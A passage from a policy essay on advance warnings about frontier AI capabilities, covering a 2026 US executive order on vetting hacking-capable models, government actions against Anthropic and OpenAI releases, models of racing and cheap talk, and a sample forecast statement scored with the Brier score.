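| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary, for models that pass a classified hacking benchmark | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Several federal agencies | None under the order |

### Executive Order 14409

The newest US arrangement is an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a three-step process.

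First, federal agencies develop classified tests for hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses them to decide whether a model counts as a *covered frontier model*, and a developer can ask for this decision while the model is in development. Next, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to better secure critical infrastructure.

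Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although people often describe them as the time before public release. The public would get the model later still, so infrastructure operators could have more than 30 days in total. However, the order sets no minimum for either the government's access or the partners' stage, and "up to 30 days" of government access could mean only two days.

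An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and was also voluntary, according to *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* by Gizmodo, which obtained a copy after Trump called off the signing in May. Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness. Citing an unnamed source, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Sacks and an economic official, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause against licensing. The signed order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

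The order's tests measure hacking ability directly, which avoids the main weakness of thresholds based on size. They would catch a small model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. But they cover only cybersecurity, so a model with ordinary hacking skills and a jump in biology wouldn't qualify. They also require a working model, which means the government can't use them to learn about a jump before training.

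Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail them, and for attackers to learn what officials fear most. It also prevents network operators from knowing what a model had to do to qualify. The clause that lets officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" doesn't mention operators.

The order also directs agencies to prepare defenders. It calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But the order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse work, hadn't specifically requested funding for it for 2027.

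### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The order allowed 60 days to write the framework. Two large releases came before it was ready, and the government intervened in both.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from the models. The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government didn't publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's account that the directive cited "national security authorities".

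On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement once Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

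The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

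### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about the secrecy, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

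Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended meetings about it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would join the review. The framework probably wouldn't cover smaller developers, and those who weren't invited to the meetings didn't know what it contained.

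The framework excludes open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Submission is voluntary, and the United States can't compel a developer in Beijing to take part. But in August, GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, may have ended defenders' head start on many flaws. The US government can test such a model after its release, when attackers also have access to it.

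Outsiders also don't know who the trusted partners are, or whether they include any foreign governments. This affects which countries a warning could reach, which matters because a British hospital runs much of the same software as an American one.

On 6 October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much industry had influenced the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still unpublished a week later, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

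### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the government's actions together amount to a licensing system, though he concedes that no single one does. The government used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, a rival limited its own release at the government's request and waited for further tests before launching widely. Conner interprets the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

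A White House official rejected this description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on when and how to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's clause against licensing.

That clause is narrower than the reply suggests. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only how agencies may read that section of the order, not their powers under other laws, which a later section explicitly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. For 18 days, Anthropic needed permission to serve foreign customers, and in practice it couldn't serve anyone without that permission.

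The OpenAI case is less clear. The company had not asked for anyone's permission and could in principle have refused the request. Because it agreed, we can't tell whether it could have released its model on schedule without being punished. The government had just taken the best products of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, which would make most companies cautious.

The order contains no penalty for staying out of the framework, but Levi and colleagues warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners themselves.

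Conner's description therefore fits June and July quite well. It is less certain that it fits the period since, because there were only two cases and both came before the framework was finished. A formal licence would in some ways be easier for companies, because a licensing law normally sets out criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, which they can plan around. Anthropic and OpenAI received a request or an order, and could only negotiate.

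The strongest concern is favouritism. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February that had gone to court, so officials might have treated it more harshly than other companies. The request to OpenAI, which had a contract with the same department, suggests that the government was also worried about hacking in general. Because the rules are secret, a future administration could clear a friendly company in a week and hold its competitor for months, and outsiders could not check whether favouritism was the reason.

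Conner accepts government power over releases in principle, and grants that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A duty to disclose would also help defenders. If the government had published its reasons in June, network operators could have judged whether the danger called for urgent repairs.

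### What can a government do with 30 days?

Testing the model is the most realistic use of the time before release. The extra tests of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks, with the developer's experts available to help. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public version as possible. That makes the results more accurate, since early versions of Mythos Preview were much weaker at hacking than the one partners received. But it also leaves less time to act on the results before release.

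Thirty days is short notice for warning operators, because defenders need about 77 days on average to write and install a patch. If the government found a flaw on the first day and told the software's maker at once, a full 30-day review followed by 47 days of access for trusted partners would be just long enough. If the government kept the flaw to itself, the partners would need access for all 77 days. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days.

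Officials may not be allowed to share what they learn. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to protect developers' secrets, and the unpublished framework is supposed to spell them out. Suppose a tester finds that a model can take over the type of server most hospitals use. The tester could recommend a change of settings without mentioning the model, much as the NSA recommended new encryption in December without naming the broken method. But a hospital that doesn't know the reason may delay the change.

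A government can protect its own systems without anyone else's agreement. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the June order gave it 30 days to do so. Agencies could use the model to search their own software during the review and start repairs before any outsider knows about it. This would benefit the public if it protected tax records or air traffic control, but it would do little for a privately owned power station.

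A government that gets a powerful hacking model before anyone else can also use it for espionage. This puts the NSA in an awkward position, because it decides which models are covered, defends classified networks and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw it finds with a new model is useful for spying only until someone patches it. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw so it can be fixed or keep it secret.

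The June order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives but leaves the framework to set them, so outsiders can't see whether the limits rule out offensive use. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". That makes it harder to keep testing a model strictly separate from using it. A developer that suspected its model would be used as a weapon during the review might submit it later, or not at all.

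Early access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems holding sensitive details of models and flaws. Someone who stole a model's weights during the review would get the capability before the defenders early access was meant to help. The reported access logs and secure environments would reduce that risk, but each additional agency involved increases it.

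### Proposals for better reporting

Before Mythos Preview existed, researchers had suggested systems broader than a review of a single finished model. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed that the British government regularly collect information about advanced models, so that officials would understand the technology before they had to regulate it. Officials who first hear of a model a month before release have little to compare it with, so they are less able to recognise an unusual jump than officials who have followed the developer's training plans and test results for a year.

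*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and co-authors, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to governments. Developers could then learn from one another's mistakes, and officials could write more precise rules. Wider reporting would also reduce the risk that a government fails to act on a warning. However, test results that help a competitor improve its safeguards may also show it how to build the dangerous capability, so not every recipient could get the same report.

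The June order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches. The closest proposal to it, from O'Brien, Ee and colleagues in 2024, was a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. If NSA testers found, for example, that a model could imitate any employee's voice on the telephone, there would be no flaw to patch, and the order's clearinghouse would have no obvious place for the finding. A bank would still want to know, because it could stop approving payments by phone.

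In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, which could end California's requirement for quarterly summaries unless the bill replaced it. That requirement is one of the few in the US that cover models still in internal use.

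Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators to let states go further than federal law. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. The groups argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

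On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main terms as internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. A warning about a new model would therefore go to the company's directors, and the terms NPR describes don't require them to tell the government.

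## Can notice set off a race?

A warning meant for defenders also reaches rival developers, governments, investors and criminals. In theory, a rival may then hurry its own release, a government or investor may put more money into the competition, and an attacker may learn that a capability is possible and worth seeking. Under some conditions, notice may calm a race instead. No published source shows that the announcement of Mythos Preview made a rival release a model sooner, and the best-documented change in a rival's plans was a delay.

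### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

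A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* is 1, μ is 2, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Team A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.

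Now suppose both teams publish their capabilities, and B sees that it is only 0.3 behind. If A kept its safety at 0.75, B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.45. B would accept the added risk of disaster, because A's success is worth nothing to it. A can rule this out only by cutting its safety to 0.3, where B can't get ahead even with no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70%.

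If B's capability were 0.4, publishing would instead cut the risk from 25% to zero. B couldn't catch up even if A took every precaution, so A would take them all.

The paper's formulas average over all the capabilities that two teams might have. A low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster when *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Risk of disaster when *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
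|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases, but a developer that tests its models can't remain ignorant. The practical choice is between the lower two rows, and which is safer depends on the race. Extra competitors make published capabilities more dangerous: with five teams instead of two, the 42% rises to 67%, because the two leaders are more likely to be close in capability.

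### When a small lead isn't enough

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *d* is its lead in capability minus safety, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

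In the paper's main example, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to be worth the risk. Publication then mainly helps, because it shows weak competitors that they are far behind.

The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted that October about mass-producing missiles, but gave no proof. The US Air Force overestimated the Soviet arsenal, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet figures might have prevented that race.

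These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The paper's example of a small gap kept secret, South Africa's nuclear programme, is also strained, since South Africa was never close to matching the superpowers. The missile case is still a useful warning to AI developers that a dramatic claim without test results may alarm rivals more than a precise one would.

Whether the AI race is decisive depends on what the winner gets. Developers of commercial models have overtaken one another repeatedly, so a lead of a few weeks is seldom decisive. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, and publishing capabilities would become more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This applies to AI because the company in second place usually releases its model too.

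### Holding customers and deterring rivals

A developer may also announce early for commercial reasons. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers products that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. In its model, an early announcement can determine whether a new technology replaces an old one.

Suppose two banks each gain $3 million a year if both use the same AI system. The first decides now whether to buy, and the second decides next year, when a new system worth $2 million a year more will come out at the same price. If nobody announces the new system, the first bank buys the old one. The second then buys the old one too, because matching the first bank is worth more than the improvement. If the developer announces the new system today, the first bank may wait, and then both will buy the new one.

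An announcement can take sales from a rival before the product exists. In the 1960s the US Justice Department accused IBM of doing this by announcing its System/360 computers long before customers could buy them. IBM's defenders replied that truthful information can only help competition. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) reports that Farrell and Saloner showed why this isn't always so. Customers who wait for the new product may benefit but leave owners of the old one with fewer compatible users.

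The effect is probably weaker for AI than for 1960s computers, because many customers can switch models by changing a few settings. It is stronger for companies that have built their tools and trained their staff around one developer's products.

Advance notice may spur rivals on or discourage them. A company that expects to come second may give up, so some firms announce products they don't intend to build. But *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* finds that a firm that is good at forecasting demand sometimes does better by saying nothing, because its silence leaves rivals pessimistic about the market. When a company announces that its AI model can find thousands of security flaws, rivals learn that customers will want one.

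### Why people discount a warning

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it is free to make and isn't binding. In Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's *Vaporware* (2005), a firm knows whether its next product is good and customers don't. Every firm wants customers to wait, so every firm would call its product good, and customers learn nothing from a single announcement. If the firm will release another product later, it has a reputation to protect. More innovative firms then admit when a product is mediocre, because they expect to have good ones to announce later.

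A warning about a dangerous model also advertises it, so developers have a reason to warn even when their models aren't dangerous. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous new ability, and their developers always warn. If half of the other 80 developers also issue warnings for the publicity, only 20 of the 60 warnings are true. If all 80 do, every model comes with a warning, and the public can't use warnings to tell which models are dangerous.

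In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the April launch "very much a PR play" and said it had worked. He accepted that the new models were better at attacks, but pointed out that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper public models. In June, his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models.

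That denial goes beyond the evidence he gave. Finding a flaw that has already been described is easier than finding it in a whole program, and Epoch AI later confirmed that the model had a large lead in building exploits. But Schneier was right that Anthropic had published too little. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), he and David Lie noted that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but that the company gave no false alarm rate. The 89% figure made the findings look more serious than they later did to the maintainers fixing them, though the raters and samples differed.

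The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that in early June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause, released Fable 5 and confidentially filed for a share sale. OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development on 8 June, the same day it made its own filing. The article acknowledges that both companies may believe their warnings and want rules that would also bind their competitors. It adds that publishing a proposal commits a company to nothing, unlike a launch or a share sale.

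### Warnings that cost something

The usual way to make a warning credible is to back it with something that a speaker with nothing to warn about wouldn't do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a credible signal as a commitment that the speaker can't back out of without losing money, reputation or political support. In the example of 100 models, suppose a developer that issues a warning must also withhold its model, and only four of the 80 developers with nothing to warn about would accept that loss. The share of warnings that are right then rises from a third to 83%.

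Anthropic withheld its best model. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models. For 47 days, between the launches of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the public could buy a nearly comparable model from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. Schneier and Lie had doubts about the figures but considered the decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness".

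The cost of withholding a model is hard to measure, though. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic gave its partners is valued at Anthropic's own prices, and serving them probably cost the company less. Exclusivity also attracts customers, and a developer that is short of computing power loses little by limiting access. Withholding a model makes a warning more believable, but outside tests are better evidence of what the model can do.

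### Rival models after Mythos Preview

If the April announcement set off a race, it should be easiest to see at OpenAI, which released several hacking models in the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted defenders |
| 26 March | A leak reveals Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
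| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber for selected organisations |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 22 June | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces limits on the strongest hacking features of its coming Astra model |

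News reports often presented these releases as replies. Khaleej Times put the order of events in its headline, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026), and Schneier wrote that OpenAI "presumably" wanted some of the attention. Neither had evidence about OpenAI's plans.

The available evidence suggests that most of OpenAI's work was under way before Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April, two days after the announcement, that OpenAI was finalising a hacking product for a small group of partners. OpenAI's programme for defenders was already two months old, and according to Digital Today it had started by invitation only, with $10 million in credits. So OpenAI hadn't simply copied restricted access from Anthropic. Its post about GPT-5.4-Cyber, quoted in Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), presented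 the model as preparation for stronger OpenAI models due over the next few months.

GPT-5.5 was also well advanced. Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank of New York had been testing it for weeks before its release. Its arrival 16 days after the announcement could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, then GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at most about 40 days apart on average. If the releases were evenly spaced, at least 40% of dates would have had one within the next 16 days.

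None of this rules out a smaller effect. OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, but it could have shortened the final tests or moved the launch by a week. It had known about Mythos Preview since the public leak, 28 days before GPT-5.5 came out. Only OpenAI's internal schedule from before 26 March could settle the question, and the company hasn't published it.

Developers don't seem to have sought publicity for every release. OpenAI's June update rivalled Mythos Preview but came with much less fanfare, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

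### Governments, investors and attackers

The US government reacted to Mythos Preview mainly by trying to control releases. Within a month it was considering a formal role in vetting new models, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes Mythos as the first model to cause panic in Washington. This reaction later slowed a rival, OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that officials would approve GPT-5.6 customers one by one during its limited launch. By then the government had also seen Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the April announcement of Mythos Preview was at most one cause of the delay.

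Axios also describes Chinese developers as racing to catch up, but they were doing so before April. In August their lag in hacking was still within the range of earlier estimates, so if the announcement made them work faster, the effect isn't visible yet.

Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in late May, at a reported valuation of $965 billion. The warning may have helped raise that money by advertising the model's abilities, but the company's other products also attracted investors, and no source shows how much each contributed.

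Advance notice could encourage attackers. This is an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Suppose a criminal group could spend $1 million on building an AI hacking system that would earn $5 million if it worked. If the group thinks it has a 10% chance of success, it expects to earn only $500,000 and won't try. If a developer then shows that such systems work, without revealing how to build one, and the group raises its estimate to 50%, it expects to earn $2.5 million and the attempt becomes worthwhile.

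Evidence from 2026 that notice sets off a race is thin. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Launches New GPT-5.5 Model as Anthropic Faces Security Controversy* relays reports from 22 April that Anthropic was investigating signs of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The publicity may have attracted the intruders, but the reports don't establish that. Mosk's data on software flaws show no rise in the number that attackers exploited, though groups that started building their own tools in April may not have used them yet.

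### Ways to warn without starting a race

A developer can warn governments and selected defenders in confidence. Rivals then learn less, and the warning should be more believable because it is less useful as advertising. However, confidential briefings can also serve a commercial purpose. After announcing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, partly to sign them up as users, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Secrets also leak, as Anthropic's did in March, and partial secrecy can lead rivals to overestimate a developer's capabilities, as the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile arsenal.

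Developers could instead all publish test results on the same day each quarter. Nobody would gain attention by going first, and a result would reveal little about its developer's release date. But a new finding would go unpublished for about 45 days on average, longer than the 42 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. Urgent findings would need an exception, and a developer that used it would again attract attention.

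Pooled reporting avoids some of this. Developers would give their results to an independent institute, which might announce that at least one unreleased model can take over a simulated company network, and that operators should expect public models to do so within three months. A hospital needs to know the capability and the date, but it doesn't need to know which company built the model. In the worked example, B would learn that someone is ahead without learning that the gap is only 0.3. Rivals might still guess the company because there are so few frontier developers, and attackers would still learn that the capability exists.

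Pooling also changes who vouches for the claim. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures, such as false-alarm rates. An institute that sells no models could provide both.

A more ambitious remedy is for the leader to share some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. Two AI companies would find such a bargain harder, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. If they jointly postponed their products, customers would have less choice, and a court could treat the agreement as collusion even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members could agree not to bid against one another because competitive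 bidding endangered the public.

The legal risk is lower if each company reports separately to an institute, decides its own release date and sees only combined results. Exchanging launch plans directly is riskier because the companies could use that information to avoid competing. A law requiring the reports would remove the need for an agreement between rivals, but the institute would still have to keep each company's plans from the others.

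## Who should give notice, of what, and when?

The last of those remedies, an institute that pools test results, would still need developers to supply the results and forecasters to estimate when other companies will catch up. Each has information the others lack and its own reasons to share or withhold it.

### Developers, governments and forecasters

Developers are the first to know about a jump in capability, and only they can promise when they will release a model or which safeguards they will add. But they also decide what to leave out of their reports. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) took this as a concession that even a long report may be incomplete. Some reports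 come late or not at all. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published the model's safety test results, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

A developer is easier to believe when disclosure puts it at a disadvantage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures while acknowledging that they would show competitors more clearly where it stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting "a real cost to itself". But the figures also made OpenAI look good, because they showed its progress speeding up sharply.

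A government body can compare unreleased models from several developers, so it can predict better than any one developer when a capability will become common. It has no commercial reason to stay silent, since it sells no models, but it may have other reasons. The NSA, for instance, might not disclose an unpatched software flaw because it can use the flaw for spying. The public would have more reason to trust a testing institute that neither spies nor decides which models may be sold.

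Independent forecasters know the least about any single model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by checking them against past results. The simpler methods predict a test score directly from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The others first estimate the model's general ability, then use that to predict the score. Outsiders can use release dates even when a developer keeps everything else secret, but they can't see a jump in an unreleased model. Forecasters with a public record have a reason to be accurate, but they also have a reason to exaggerate, because dramatic forecasts attract readers.

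It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Developers would report what they observe to a testing institute and make promises about their own releases. The institute would check the reports and warn defenders. Forecasters would publish date ranges for when similar models will be widely available.

### Should notice be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal duty to warn is that the developer bears most of the burden of a warning while other people get most of the benefit. A duty would also make silence somewhat more reassuring to institutions such as hospitals. Suppose one in ten new models has a dangerous new ability, and half of the developers of those models would report it voluntarily. A developer's silence would then lower the chance that its model has such an ability from 10% to only about 5%. If a law made 95% of them report it, silence would lower the chance to about 0.6%.

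Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose a capability closer to when they notice it. Even an accurate report may come too late if it is published on the day of release.

The best argument against a duty to give notice is that it could produce many useless warnings. Developers can't list a model's skills before they train it, so their lawyers might list every conceivable danger, and readers would soon stop paying attention. A duty to report findings could also discourage testing, since a company that runs fewer tests has less to report. A detailed public notice could help attackers or spur on rivals. A reader commenting on Transformer's article asked whether governments could require disclosure "without driving models underground".

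These objections are strong against compulsory public forecasts of specific skills but much weaker against compulsory, confidential reports of test results, provided the law also specifies a minimum set of tests. Existing laws require some such reports, but often only when a model is released or after an incident.

### Matching notice to recipients

How early notice must come depends on who receives it. US credit bureaus must freeze a person's credit file within one business day of a request by phone or online. Software makers and their users need about 77 days on average to write and install a patch. The first COVID-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. US rules for registered apprenticeships usually require at least 2,000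 hours of training at work, or about a year. England published its current national curriculum in September 2013, a year before most schools had to teach it.

| Recipient | What notice would prompt | Response time | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makers | Search for flaws and write patches | Two weeks per serious flaw (Anthropic) | Confidential until a patch is ready |
| Hospitals and utilities | Install updates, stock spare parts, rehearse repairs | 63 days (Edgescan) | Public advice, confidential details |
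| Biosecurity agencies | Prepare tests and vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA | 326 days for a vaccine; target of 100 (CEPI) | Confidential |
| Labour agencies | Fund retraining | About a year (US apprenticeship rules) | Public |
| Schools | Revise courses and exams | A year (England's curriculum) | Public |
| General public | Freeze credit files, add a second login step | One business day for a freeze (US law) | Public |

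A month's notice is enough for the public and for a software maker with few flaws to fix. Schools and labour agencies need about a year, but that far ahead a developer can forecast only a range for a model's general ability. Schools and agencies should therefore start with measures that would be useful even if the forecast were wrong. For example, a school could hold more exams under supervision before it rewrites a course.

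Biosecurity agencies need to know which laboratory steps a model makes easier, but an attacker would want the same information. The public could still be told that the risk has risen, without those details.

The table leaves out some recipients, such as election officials. Bernardi and colleagues suggest these officials could prepare public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the election. An electoral commission would need public notice well before polling day because it can't reschedule the vote around a model release.

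### A specimen statement

A useful notice says how likely something is, when it might happen, how anyone could check and what the speaker will do about it. The following example is invented, including the model (Heron 5), the institute and its test.

> We began training Heron 5 today, 4 January 2027. We think there is a 70% chance that, between 1 March and 31 May 2027, it will take over the National Testing Institute's simulated hospital network against active defenders in at least five of ten attempts. The institute will run the test with our safeguards switched off and publish the result within two days. If Heron 5 passes, we will give makers of hospital software access within a week and will not release the model to the public for 90 days. If another company's public model passes first, we may release sooner, with 14 days' notice. We do not know whether Heron 5 will be able to attack medical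 devices. We will update this forecast on the first day of each month.

The 70% is a forecast, which central bankers would call Delphic guidance, and the 90 days are a promise, which they would call Odyssean. Ninety days would be enough for an average patch, which takes 77. An outside institute decides whether the forecast came true, so the developer can't confirm its own warning by reclassifying a model. A hospital should still read the 70% as the chance that Heron 5 passes the test, not the chance that someone will attack the hospital.

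The *Brier score* measures how good such a forecast was. It is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Heron 5 passes, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the forecast scores 0.49.

| Stated probability | Score if Heron 5 passes | Score if it fails | Average if seven in ten such models pass |
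|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Exaggerating can improve a developer's score on a single forecast, since a 90% forecast scores best if Heron 5 passes. Over many forecasts it makes the average score worse, because a developer gets the lowest (best) average by stating its true belief. One score is therefore weak evidence about a developer's honesty, but 20 scores would be much stronger evidence.

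The scores can also show how much a developer's inside knowledge improves its forecasts. If an independent forecaster had used public trends to put the chance at 40%, it would score 0.36 when Heron 5 passed, against the developer's 0.09. If developers regularly beat outsiders by that much, a duty to publish would give the public information it couldn't get from trends. Otherwise, the public could rely on the outsiders' forecasts.

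A developer might protect its score by delaying the test until June. The institute could prevent this by fixing the test date in advance and counting a missed test as a failure. The Brier score also doesn't measure whether the developer keeps its promise, so a developer could forecast perfectly and still release the model after 30 days.

### Promises to slow down

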